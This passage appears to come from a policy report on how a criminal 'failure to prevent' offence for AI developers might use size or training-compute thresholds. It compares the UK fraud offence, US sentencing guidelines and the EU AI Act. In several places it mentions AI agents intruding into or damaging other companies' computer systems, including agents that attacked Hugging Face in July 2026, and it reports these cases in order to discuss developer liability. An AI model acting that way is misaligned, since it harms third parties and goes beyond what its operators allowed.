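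Lord Garnier, a Conservative peer and barrister, then offered to exempt only micro-businesses, with limits of around ten employees, £632,000 of turnover and £316,000 of assets. In a speech of 11 September reproduced by Parallel Parliament, he estimated that a small or medium-sized firm would need to spend £2,000 to £4,000 to prepare, and some low-risk firms nothing. For comparison, he quoted a haulage director who said one lorry cost £20,000 a year to run. Peers backed him by 211 to 185. *MPs overturn peers' attempts to strengthen crackdown on dirty money* (Connor, 2023) reported that two days later MPs voted by 276 to 210 to reject this change and another on legal costs.

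In October Garnier went further and offered to exempt small firms as well. A firm would be small if it met at least two of three conditions: turnover of no more than £10.2m, assets of no more than £5.1m, and no more than 50 employees. The Home Office minister, Lord Sharpe, replied that this version would still cost medium-sized firms a one-off £300m and nearly £40m a year. He also feared that lawyers and consultants would distract managers from running their businesses.

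Garnier mainly argued that criminal law should be the same for everyone. He said that the bribery and tax-evasion offences exempt nobody, and that the Theft Act makes no allowance for a burglar's height. Lord Agnew added that makers of small cars still have to fit seat belts. Peers supported the compromise by 245 to 204 on 18 October, according to Parallel Parliament. MPs rejected it, the Lords gave way on 25 October, and the bill became law the next day with the government's threshold intact.

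### How much the exemption saves

The minister could be right about the total cost and Garnier about the cost per firm, since a million firms spending £4,000 each would spend £4bn. Garnier's range also fits the average spending on anti-bribery procedures in the 2014 survey.

However, the government's figures do not support its case against the October compromise. One-off costs of £300m and ten years of recurring costs come to about £700m, less than a fifth of the £4bn. If the two estimates cover similar periods, exempting small firms would have removed most of the cost, and the government was opposing the compromise to avoid the rest.

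Agnew called the October figures "specious" because nobody had seen a proper analysis of them, and Lord Eatwell complained that the minister had offered no comparison of costs with benefits. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2024), which independently reviews the government's estimates of what regulation will cost, did not issue its opinion on the fraud offence until about a year after the bill became law.

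### The six developers under each version

Suppose that an AI offence had used one of the thresholds debated in 2023. The six example developers would have fared as follows.

| Developer | No exemption (June) | Micro-businesses exempt (September) | Small firms exempt (October) | The Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Pre-revenue lab | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
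| Open-weight lab | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Fine-tuner | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| University | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Volunteer group | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |

The volunteers are outside every version because of their legal form, since the offence covers only incorporated bodies and partnerships.

The pre-revenue lab's $2bn is roughly eighty times the asset limit, but it has only 40 staff and no turnover, so it meets one of the three conditions and would be exempt however much money it had. Garnier's October compromise would not have covered the lab either, because with so few staff and no turnover it counts as small.

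Even Garnier's September draft would have missed the lab, apparently by accident, because it gave the middle tier upper limits as well as lower ones. A firm's assets counted towards that tier only if they were above £316,000 but below £18m. The lab's assets are too high and its turnover is too low, so it meets only the staff test and is neither "non-micro" nor "large". A draft that exempted firms meeting two of the three micro-business limits would have covered the lab, which has far too many assets and too many staff to count as a micro-business.

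The offence covers the open-weight lab because it has 300 staff and £75m of turnover, although its model took one-fortieth of the compute that the pre-revenue lab used. The university's model took one two-hundredth of the pre-revenue lab's compute. A prosecutor could therefore charge the developers of these two much smaller models but not the pre-revenue lab, whose model might be far more capable.

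### Whether the reasons for the exemption apply to AI

Ministers had a better argument than cost for exempting small firms. Lord Sharpe relied on the Law Commission's finding that small companies are easier to convict under the ordinary law. He could therefore say that the law still applied to small firms, but in a different way.

He could not say this about AI, where there may be no human crime to charge. Exempting small developers from the AI offence would leave open the gap in liability that Slabe wants to close. If an exempt developer's agents hacked another company, the developer would usually face no criminal liability unless someone at the firm had a guilty state of mind or had broken some other duty, such as one under health and safety law.

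Hollinrake's figure of half the economy is also less reassuring when applied to AI. Companies that do more business presumably have more opportunities to defraud people. But the pre-revenue lab sells nothing, so exempting it would barely change the figure. A more useful figure would be the proportion of dangerous systems whose developers the AI offence covers.

A general size limit can also exclude most firms in a high-risk sector. Dame Margaret Hodge, a Labour MP, told the Commons that lawyers were among the key enablers of fraud and money laundering, yet the offence would cover only about 100 of the UK's 10,400 law firms. Buckland complained that the government had borrowed the threshold from modern slavery legislation without giving a separate reason to use it for economic crime. A legislature would have even less reason to expect the same threshold to suit AI.

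The strength of the cost argument depends on which businesses the AI offence covers. If it applies only to developers of powerful models, the total cost would be modest even if each spent heavily on testing, because there are few of them. The total could be very large if the offence applies to every business that adapts a chatbot and puts it on a website, and most of the money would go on systems that are unlikely to do serious harm. Exempting those businesses makes sense, but the low risk of their systems is a better reason than the size of the business.

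### Splitting the business

Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, warned that corrupt people might set up a "whole hive of small businesses", each with a turnover just below the £36m limit. Hollinrake thought it would be extraordinary to set up a business only to stay below the limit. The rule on groups prevents the simplest version of the scheme Byrne described, because a parent company can't escape the offence by dividing itself into subsidiaries.

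More elaborate ways of dividing a business might keep it below the size threshold. The test defines a group as a parent undertaking and its subsidiaries. If two founders personally own five companies, with no holding company above them, section 202 appears to give a court no basis for adding the five together. Companies connected only by contract also remain separate, so one could train a model, another own the computers and a third sell access to the public. A large technology company could finance all three without bringing them into its group, as long as it did not control them.

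An AI developer may not need any such scheme, because it can finish a dangerous model before it sells anything, whereas fraudsters who sell things to the public have turnover to hide. Its recorded assets can also be small without any intent to avoid the law, because accounts generally treat research spending as an expense. If the pre-revenue lab spent nearly all its $2bn on rented computers, its year-end balance sheet might show less than £18m in assets, even though it now had the model.

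An AI statute could reduce the problem by counting all entities under common control together, whether a company or an individual controls them. Attaching the threshold to the model would be simpler, since splitting a company does not change the size of its training run.

### The one-year lag

The size test uses the financial year before the fraud, which gives a company time to learn that the offence covers it. This makes little difference for a slow-growing business, but a fast-growing one can remain exempt long after it has become large.

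Suppose the pre-revenue lab's financial year is the calendar year, and it keeps its $2bn. It starts 2027 with 40 staff and hires steadily until it has 400 in December. It passes 250 in August, but its average for the year is 220, so it does not count as large in 2028 either. The offence first covers it on 1 January 2029, more than sixteen months after it passed 250 staff. A newly formed company has no preceding financial year, so on the wording of the Act it can't be large in its first. It may still be liable as the subsidiary of a large parent.

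The *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* treats a fraud that continues from one financial year into the next as committed on its last day. This shortens the lag slightly, because a growing company that was exempt when the fraud began might be covered by the time it ended.

Timing is a further difficulty with AI, because a model may cause harm years after its developer released it, whereas a fraud and the failure to prevent it usually happen at about the same time. By then a start-up might have thousands of staff, or a once-large company might have shrunk to a handful. If the law measured size in the year before the harm, it could exempt a company that was large when it skipped its safety tests. It would be fairer to measure size when the developer made the decisions the court is examining, such as releasing the model.

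### Repairing the threshold

During the Commons debate, Hollinrake mistakenly told MPs that the threshold was "one of these three" conditions and that the asset limit was £8m. The Act requires two conditions, and the asset limit is £18m. The rule he described would be one possible fix, because it would extend the offence to the pre-revenue lab based on its assets alone.

In general criminal law, requiring only one condition would bring in some odd defendants, such as a company with two employees and one valuable office building. This would be less of a problem for an AI offence, which would apply only to organisations that develop AI. Even if the company commissioned a simple booking assistant, it would need to do little to meet the graded defence. Requiring only one condition would still miss a lab that had spent its money before the end of the year, and it would not address the case of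 the fine-tuner.

A spending condition would deal with the first of these gaps. The law could count what a developer spent on AI over the previous three years, so that money used for training would still count after it left the balance sheet. The definition would need to value free or discounted computing at its market price, since cloud companies could otherwise help a developer stay below the threshold.

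A compute condition is more direct. The offence might cover any organisation, whatever its size, that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which would catch the pre-revenue lab as well as the large one. There would be no need to wait for annual accounts, and dividing the company would not change the compute figure. The condition has to be an alternative to the size test, because the pre-revenue lab would escape again if a developer had to meet both, as with the combined compute and revenue tests in recent US laws.

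The best adaptation of the UK threshold would therefore cover any developer that met either the existing size test or a compute test, with what each had to do depending on the graded defence. This would still exempt the fine-tuner, which used only 10²⁰ FLOP. The exemption would spare the fine-tuner very little expense, because its most useful precaution, comparing the model's refusals before and after fine-tuning, is cheap. To cover the fine-tuner, the law would have to abandon the threshold, as the Lords wanted in June 2023, or base it on what the modified model can do.

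The Act also lets ministers make regulations that change the definition of a large organisation or remove the size requirement altogether, after consulting the Scottish government and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice. In the final debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *All 8 Lord Sharpe of Epsom contributions* (2023), Sharpe promised to keep the threshold under review and change it if the evidence required. Section 201 was still unchanged in May 2026. The Home Office's cost-benefit assessment, *Introducing a Failure to Prevent Fraud offence covering all large organisations*, gives March 2030 as the policy's review date, whereas an earlier Home Office assessment gave October 2026.

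Such a long wait may be acceptable for fraud, where investigators see many cases and can notice if small firms are causing a growing share of the damage. With AI, the first clear evidence that the threshold was too high might be a disaster caused by an exempt developer, and new regulations could not make that developer guilty retrospectively. Ministers should therefore have to review an AI threshold every year and be able to lower it based on test results, before any harm occurs. Because lowering it would expose more organisations to prosecution, each change should need a vote in both Houses.

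## How US sentencing and prosecution guidance adjusts for company size

A company charged in the UK with failing to prevent bribery or fraud can be acquitted if it proves that it had good procedures. This is generally not a defence in US federal courts, where a company is liable for crimes its agents commit on its behalf, even if it tried hard to stop them. Its compliance programme still affects whether prosecutors charge it and how much a judge fines it. Under US guidance, a simpler programme can be enough for a small company, and a large company can be fined more for the same offence.

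### Charging decisions

The Justice Department announced in 1999 that prosecutors would consider whether a company had an adequate compliance programme when deciding whether to charge it, according to Grilli, Maass and Ray (2022) in *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*. All three worked for the US Sentencing Commission, which writes the sentencing rules for federal courts. A good programme does not absolve the company, but it may lead prosecutors to defer the case or find another way to make the company change its practices.

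The department first published its guidance for judging these programmes, the Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs, in 2017 and updated it in 2019 and 2020. Grilli and colleagues describe the updated guidance as requiring prosecutors to ask whether a programme is well designed, whether the company applies it earnestly and in good faith, and whether it works in practice. An AI lab would fail on good faith if it had an excellent testing policy but let staff skip the tests before a launch. It would have trouble showing that its programme worked in practice if, like Anthropic, it discovered its own intrusions only when another company's intrusions made the news.

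The more detailed topics in the guidance come from the Sentencing Commission's definition of an effective programme, which makes allowances for small organisations. But the department has also called for chief compliance officers to have "true independence, authority, and stature within the company", and the pre-revenue lab, with 40 staff, may not have a compliance officer.

If companies are automatically liable, a prosecutor and a sentencing judge therefore still have to decide what a small company should have done, instead of a jury. This is worse for a careful small developer, which can't insist on an acquittal and has to rely on the prosecutor's discretion.

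### What counts as an effective programme

Section 8B2.1 of the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025) requires an organisation to exercise due diligence to prevent and detect crime, and to promote a culture of ethical conduct and respect for the law. At a minimum, it must:

- set standards and procedures for preventing and detecting crime;
- have a board that understands and oversees the programme, a senior manager with overall responsibility, and someone who runs it from day to day with adequate resources and direct access to the board;
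- make reasonable efforts to keep people with a record of misconduct out of positions of authority;
- train its directors, its staff and, where appropriate, its agents;
- monitor and periodically evaluate the programme, and let staff report suspected crimes without fear of retaliation;
- reward compliance, and discipline people who commit crimes or fail to take reasonable steps to stop them;
- respond properly to any crime it detects, and change the programme if necessary.

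A company must also periodically assess which crimes its business makes likely and adjust its compliance programme to address them. For example, a company whose sales staff can set prices needs procedures against price-fixing. One offence does not necessarily show that the programme was ineffective.

Every organisation has to meet all these requirements, but the "formality and scope" of what it must do depends on its size. Under the commentary, a large organisation should use more formal methods and spend more. A small one must show "the same degree of commitment" but can use simpler means. Its directors can manage the programme themselves, train staff at informal meetings and monitor them by walking around the office. It can use existing staff instead of hiring compliance officers, and copy good programmes from similar organisations.

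This practical advice dates from 2004. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Special Characteristics of the Organization* (1998) said little about size except that larger organisations should typically have more formal programmes and written policies. According to Grilli and colleagues, the 2004 changes responded to concerns that small organisations had too little incentive to develop programmes.

Much of the advice would suit a small AI developer, but monitoring by walking around would not. It works for a sales team, but not for software agents that send thousands of messages overnight. The word "scope" is also risky, because a small lab could use it to argue that it need not test for as many dangers. An AI statute should let a developer's size affect how formal its procedures are, but not their scope.

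The definition would also need a more basic change. A compliance programme here is one designed to prevent and detect criminal conduct, and an "agent" is an individual authorised to act for the organisation. An AI agent is not an individual and can't commit a crime, so a company could meet every requirement without doing anything to control its models.

### The culpability score

A judge who uses the Sentencing Commission's formula begins with a base fine, which measures how serious the offence was. The base fine is normally the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table of offence levels, the company's gain from the offence, and any loss the company caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The judge then works out a culpability score under section 8C2.5, and this score determines the multipliers that turn the base fine into a range of possible fines.

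Every organisation starts with five points. The judge adds more if people in authority took part in the offence, condoned it or were wilfully ignorant of it. The number of points added depends mainly on headcount.

| Employees | Whose involvement counts | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 or more | A senior executive, or tolerance by people in authority throughout the organisation | 5 |
| 1,000 or more | The same | 4 |
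| 200 or more | The same | 3 |
| 50 or more | Anyone with substantial authority | 2 |
| 10 or more | Anyone with substantial authority | 1 |
| Under 10 | – | 0 |

People with substantial authority include plant managers, sales managers and anyone else with real discretion, such as the power to negotiate important contracts. The judge uses the highest figure that applies, so a company of 5,000 gets only two points if the only person involved was a plant manager. Each of the top three levels can also apply to a division that has the number of employees that level requires, if the people who run the division were involved.

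The judge then adds one or two points for similar misconduct in the past ten years, one or two for breaching a court order or probation, and three for obstructing justice. An effective compliance programme takes off three points. Accepting responsibility takes off one point, two if the company also cooperated fully, or five if it also reported the offence promptly and before exposure or investigation was imminent.

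A final score of five produces a fine of one to two times the base. Each further point raises the minimum multiplier by 0.2 and the maximum by 0.4, up to two to four times the base at a score of ten or more. Each point below five lowers them by the same amounts, down to a score of one. At zero or below, the fine is 5% to 20% of the base.

A company normally loses the three-point reduction for its programme if a senior executive was involved in the offence. If the organisation has fewer than 200 employees, the judge only presumes that its programme was ineffective, and the organisation can try to prove otherwise. Before 2004, small organisations could not do this.

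Small firms may find this concession hard to use. If the chief executive ran the compliance programme and ignored the offence, the firm has to convince a judge that the programme was effective anyway.

Since 2010 there has been another way to keep the reduction, open to organisations of every size. It has four conditions:

- the people who run the programme must report directly to the board;
- the programme must have detected the offence before outsiders did or were likely to;
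- the company must have reported the offence promptly;
- nobody who ran the programme can have been involved.

A large company with a separate compliance department can meet the last condition much more easily. The commentary on size allows an eight-person firm to have its chief executive run the programme, but the firm then cannot use this exception if she is involved in an offence.

### The scores of three example developers

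If Congress created an AI offence, the formula would apply only if the Sentencing Commission added that offence to the types it covers. Environmental crimes, for example, are not covered, so judges set those fines under general statutory factors.

Suppose that at the large lab, the pre-revenue lab and the fine-tuner, an executive hears that the company's AI agents are contacting outside computers and does not investigate. The agents then damage another company's systems. Assume that the new law treats the executive's failure to investigate as wilful ignorance of the offence, that the base fine is $10m in each case, and that the statutory maximum is too high to limit the fine. None of the companies has a record of misconduct or an effective programme, and none obstructs the investigation. All cooperate fully and accept responsibility once investigators arrive.

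| | Large lab | Pre-revenue lab | Fine-tuner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 5,000 | 40 | 8 |
| Starting score | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Executive's wilful ignorance | +5 | +1 | 0 |
| Cooperation and acceptance of responsibility | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Final score | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Multipliers | 1.6–3.2 | 0.8–1.6 | 0.6–1.2 |
| Fine | $16m–$32m | $8m–$16m | $6m–$12m |

The large lab's fine is exactly twice the pre-revenue lab's. But the large lab takes in $32m in less than six hours, so the extra points would barely affect its finances. The pre-revenue lab's maximum fine would be 0.8% of its assets. The fine-tuner, with £0.5m of turnover, could not pay even the minimum fine. If an organisation cannot pay a fine even in instalments, a judge can reduce it, but only as far as necessary to avoid substantially jeopardising the organisation's survival. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, 23 of the 110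 organisations sentenced in fiscal 2025 were unable to pay some or all of their fine.

The result depends heavily on who ignored the warning. If the leader of a small research team at the large lab had ignored it, the lab would have received two extra points instead of five, for a final score of five and a fine of $10m to $20m. A similar team leader at the pre-revenue lab would still add one point, so the large lab's fine would be only a quarter higher than the pre-revenue lab's.

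An effective programme could also change the order. If the pre-revenue lab persuaded the judge that its programme was effective despite the executive's lapse, its score would fall to one and its fine to between $2m and $4m. The fine-tuner's score would fall to zero and its fine to between $0.5m and $2m. The large lab would have to meet the four conditions, but it would then probably also get five points off for reporting the offence instead of two for cooperating, which would lower its score to two and its fine to between $4m and $8m.

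Base fines set by the table will rise for offences committed from 1 November 2026, unless Congress intervenes. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), the base fine for offence level 28 will increase from $10m to $15m. All the fines in the example would then be 50% higher.

### How often courts have granted the reduction

Federal courts sentenced 4,946 organisations between fiscal 1992 and 2021. They applied the fine formula to 2,421 of them, and Grilli and colleagues found that only 11 received the reduction for an effective compliance programme. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations* shows that the reduction was still rare in fiscal 2025, when one organisation out of 36 received it.

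One reason is that nearly 90% of the organisations sentenced over the thirty years had no compliance programme. Another is that 58% of those fined under the formula received extra points because people in authority had taken part in or tolerated the offence. Such involvement often rules out the reduction.

The figures also omit the cases in which a programme may have helped most. The Sentencing Commission counts convictions, not agreements under which prosecutors decline or defer a case. A company with a very good programme may have prevented the crime or persuaded prosecutors not to pursue it. Grilli and colleagues suggest that not having a programme may make prosecution more likely. This is plausible, but testing it would require comparable figures for companies that were never charged.

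Six of the 11 organisations that obtained the reduction had fewer than 50 employees. Seven had received extra points for the involvement of people in authority, so such involvement did not always rule out the reduction. None of the 11 had reported its own offence. With so few cases and no detailed descriptions of the programmes, a small AI developer could learn little about what a judge would accept.

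Large companies seldom receive the biggest increases, partly because most convicted organisations are small. About 70% of those sentenced over the thirty years had fewer than 50 employees, and 6% had 1,000 or more. In fiscal 2025 the share with at least 1,000 employees had risen to 19%, but only three organisations received the full five points for involvement. Most businesses are small, and large ones may be better at negotiating agreements that keep them out of the figures, so these proportions do not show that prosecutors single out small firms.

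### Adapting the formula for AI

The Sentencing Commission gives three reasons for adding points. An organisation is more to blame when its managers are involved. Managers of larger organisations tend to be more professional, so their involvement is a greater breach of trust. And when managers tolerate crime throughout a large organisation, there is a greater risk of crimes besides the one before the court.

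The argument about trust also holds for AI. A large lab can afford experts, outside testers and a separate safety team, so an executive there has less excuse for ignoring a warning. The argument is a useful addition to the UK approach, in which size mostly affects what procedures a court expects.

Headcount is not a fair guide to how much an AI developer can do, and the argument about further crimes depends on it being one. The pre-revenue lab has fewer than 1% of the large lab's staff but used 40% as much training compute. A few people can also run hundreds of agents, none of which counts as an employee. A lab that used agents instead of hiring would keep its score low while increasing the damage it could do. A university with 6,000 staff that trained a far smaller model than the large lab could receive the same five points if one of its senior administrators had ignored a warning.

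Training compute should not replace headcount throughout the score either, because it is a poor indicator of how professional a developer's managers are. Using separate measures for separate purposes would be better. Spending on AI development could determine how many points an executive's involvement adds, since it indicates what the developer could have afforded to do. The model's danger should affect the base fine, which is meant to reflect how serious the offence was.

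The present base fine would fit poorly with an offence based on negligence, such as Slabe's. Victims' losses count directly only if the company caused them at least recklessly, although they can also affect the offence level. The definition of gain is more helpful because it includes money saved by not testing a product as required. A lab that skipped $30m of mandatory safety tests could face a base fine of at least $30m, even if it earned nothing from the model.

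Danger that causes no financial loss has less influence on the fine. Until November 2025, policy statements in the guidelines allowed judges to depart from the normal fine range for a risk of death or a threat to national security. The Sentencing Commission deleted these statements when it abolished such departures. Judges still consider these dangers when they choose a fine within the range, and they must consider the general statutory purposes of sentencing.

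The definition of wilful ignorance would also need to change. It covers someone who doesn't investigate whether unlawful conduct has occurred, despite knowing of circumstances that would lead a reasonable person to investigate. An executive who cancels a safety test before a model's release might fall outside this definition, because nothing unlawful has happened yet. For AI, the definition should also cover deliberately avoiding information about a model's dangers.

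If Congress adopted a UK-style defence, the three-point reduction would become almost useless. A developer with reasonable procedures would be acquitted, so nearly every convicted developer would have failed to prove it had them. The law could instead give partial credit. When choosing a fine within the range, a judge can already consider under the guidelines that a company met some but not all of the conditions for a reduction. A volunteer-run or very small developer that had tested its model honestly but inadequately would then fare better than one that had done nothing.

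Whether an organisation is put on probation can also depend on its size. A court must order probation if an organisation has 50 or more employees and lacks an effective compliance programme when sentenced. Probation can last up to five years, and its conditions can include setting up such a programme. Courts have ordered about a fifth of the organisations sentenced since fiscal 2000 to set one up. The pre-revenue lab and the fine-tuner are too small for the 50-employee rule, but a court can still order probation on other grounds, including to ensure changes that would make another offence less likely.

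For a small developer, remedial orders may be more useful than a fine it can't pay. A court can already order a company to remedy the harm from an offence and reduce the risk of further harm, for example by recalling a product. If the court can reasonably estimate the future harm, it can make the company pay into a trust fund to address it. Since a recall can't retrieve published weights, a trust fund is worth considering for an open-weight developer that can afford one. For AI developers, probation should depend on whether the convicted company still controls or is building a dangerous model, with no minimum number of staff.

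## The EU's training-compute thresholds for developers and fine-tuners

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, classifies general-purpose AI models mainly by training compute. The classification doesn't depend on a developer's staff numbers or turnover, so the pre-revenue lab that the UK fraud offence would exempt falls well inside the EU's strictest category. The Act is regulation rather than criminal law. Developers have duties whether or not their models do harm, and the penalty for a breach is a fine from the European Commission. But a legislature drafting an AI offence could borrow the Act's thresholds.

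### How developers estimate training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods. One starts from the design of the model. For many large language models, training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model processes in training. The 6 arises because the computer performs about two operations per parameter to predict each token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. If the open-weight lab's model has 70 billion parameters and trained on 12 trillion tokens, the calculation is 6 × (7×10¹⁰) × (1.2×10¹³), or about 5×10²⁴ FLOP.

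The other method multiplies the number of processors by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the average fraction of that speed they achieved. One of the Commission's examples is an image generator trained for 200,000 processor-hours on processors with a peak speed of 300 trillion operations a second. If they averaged half that speed, the total is about 10²³ FLOP. At that average speed, one such processor would do the fine-tuner's 10²⁰ FLOP in about eight days.

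The Commission accepts an estimate of training compute that the developer believes is within 30% of the true figure, and expects the developer to record the assumptions behind it.

Deciding which computation to count is harder than adding it up. For its upper threshold, the Commission counts all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning by the developer and the generation of private training data. If a lab generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. It need not count safety tests. This exclusion is sensible, because otherwise a lab would move closer to the threshold by testing more. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, preferred to count only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, because later stages usually add little to the total and developers repeat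 them many times.

### The two thresholds

The lower threshold is 10²³ FLOP. The Commission treats a model trained with more than this as a general-purpose AI model if it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This test is only indicative, because a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP does not qualify if it can only transcribe speech, and an unusually versatile model qualifies even below the threshold.

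The Commission chose the threshold of 10²³ FLOP after looking at eight models with very roughly a billion parameters each. Training compute did not always rise with parameter count. A model with 3.8 billion parameters used less than 10²³ FLOP, while one with 0.6 billion used more because it was trained on eleven times as much data.

The provider of a general-purpose model, meaning the organisation that puts it on the EU market under its own name, must:

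- keep technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the material it used for training;
- appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere.

Some open-source models are exempt from parts of this list. None of these duties directly requires the provider to prevent harm, so the lower threshold would be a poor guide to who should face a failure-to-prevent offence.

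Article 51 of the Act itself sets the upper threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act presumes that a model above it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That makes it a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, so its provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from intruders. These duties last for the model's whole life, which the Commission considers to begin with the main training run. A court would probably expect similar measures under a graded defence, so a developer that had performed these duties would already have much of its evidence.

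Developers plan large training runs well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the compute before they start. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the upper threshold or learning that it will. An offence with a similar threshold would therefore give a developer time to arrange its precautions before the model exists.

If the five developers that trained their own models all made ones that generate text, the thresholds classify the six as follows.

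| Developer | Compute | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Large lab | 5×10²⁶ FLOP | 50 times the upper threshold |
| Pre-revenue lab | 2×10²⁶ FLOP | 20 times the upper threshold |
| Open-weight lab | 5×10²⁴ FLOP | General-purpose; half the upper threshold |
| University | 10²⁴ FLOP | General-purpose; a tenth of the upper threshold |
| Volunteer group | 3×10²³ FLOP | General-purpose; 3% of the upper threshold |
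| Fine-tuner | 10²⁰ FLOP, for the modification | Far below the threshold for modifiers |

This order is better than the one the UK size test produces, because it puts the pre-revenue lab next to the large lab. The fines fit the two labs less well. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. That is $1.5bn for the large lab but €15m for the pre-revenue lab, which is less than 1% of its assets.

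The Act also leaves a gap for some unreleased models, which an AI offence should not copy. Its duties fall on developers that put a model on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before then. The Commission counts some internal uses as putting a model on the market, such as running it in a process essential to a service for customers. A laboratory test would not obviously qualify, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in one. Slabe's offence would cover internal use, so its compute threshold should apply as soon as training reaches it, even if the developer never releases the model.

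### Exceptions above and below the upper threshold

A provider whose model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider has to supply the evidence, such as the model's scores on standard tests. The duties apply while the Commission considers the case, and end only if it accepts the arguments.

A provider can't use its safeguards to argue that its model falls outside the systemic-risk category. In the Commission's view, a dangerous model with good safeguards still poses a risk that somebody must keep assessing. An AI offence should follow the same rule, because otherwise a lab could argue that the precautions it had taken exempted it from the duty to take them.

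Conversely, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria are in Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*. They include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute, and the model's reach, including its business users. The Commission could therefore designate the open-weight lab's model if thousands of companies came to depend on it.

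The Commission can act on its own initiative or on an alert from a scientific panel. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the panel has 60 independent experts and has held its first meeting. The extra duties begin when the Commission informs the provider, which must then wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

Designation could correct some of the misclassifications that result from a compute threshold, but only if officials or experts notice the model before it does harm. Criminal liability based on designation could not cover earlier conduct, because a developer has to be able to know that an offence applies to it. A published open-weight model would already be on other people's computers by the time it was designated.

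### An ageing threshold

Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the upper threshold reflected the technology of two and a half years earlier, and that tens of models would probably cross it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

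The Digital Omnibus amendments, which took effect on 27 July 2026, also left the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, as the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51* shows. They did not suspend or postpone the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned safety and security. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, which suggests that the lower threshold already covers a good number of developers.

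The upper threshold has become dated because training runs have grown so fast. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer that trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP would be using about 32 times as much two and a half years later. Open-weight models have crossed the threshold too. RTR, the Austrian regulator, estimates that Meta used about 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3 405B, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

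The European Commission can amend the threshold. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states that the figure should change with the technology and that any threshold should strongly predict a model's capabilities and risks. Whether the figure should rise or fall is less clear. Heim and Koessler point out that better training methods are a reason to lower it, because they allow developers to produce a given capability with less compute. But regulators might raise it if models of a certain size turn out to be harmless, or if cheaper computing brings in many small developers that can't easily bear the duties.

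The Act's definition supports raising the threshold, because "high-impact capabilities" are defined by comparison with the most advanced models. As those models improve, a developer can more easily argue that its older model no longer belongs among them. This comparison makes sense for focusing a regulator's attention on the frontier, but it would be a bad rule for a criminal offence, because a model that can help someone attack a hospital's computers doesn't become safe when a rival releases a better one. The hospital may have improved its defences in the meantime, which is a good reason to expect less of the developer. But the law should measure the danger directly, not by comparing the model with its competitors.

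### Whether compute is a good measure of danger

The best argument for using training compute is that it is related to what models can do. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and how accurately a model predicts data. Heim and Koessler reason that more accurate models tend to be more capable, and that more capable models are more dangerous if someone misuses them or if they pursue the wrong goals. People also rely on them more, so failures matter more.

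According to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, Anthropic describes its Claude Mythos as a general-purpose model, and the model's strength in finding security flaws appears to come from a broader ability to understand and modify software. This is a single case, described largely by the model's maker, but it suggests that a lab can create a dangerous model without intending to.

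A developer can also calculate compute before training, and a company that rents out processors can confirm the figure without seeing the model. A prosecutor could prove it from invoices and usage logs. A developer could evade the threshold by using less compute, but would generally get a less capable model. Because compute is expensive, the threshold tends to spare developers with little money, though not always, since the volunteer group received its compute as a donation.

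Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, questioned in a 2024 paper whether compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that compute thresholds might soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she had overlooked the thresholds' purpose. They regard compute as an initial filter to select models for notification and testing, and would normally use the test results to decide which safeguards a model needs. They concede that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm.

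The two sides therefore disagree more about how accurate a filter needs to be than about how accurate compute is. Heim and Koessler have the better argument on that question, because a mistaken notification does a developer little harm. A mistake in a criminal trial does much more. In an AI offence, compute could reasonably determine who must test a model for dangerous abilities, but not whether the developer's precautions were good enough.

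There are four main ways for a model below the threshold to be more dangerous than its compute suggests.

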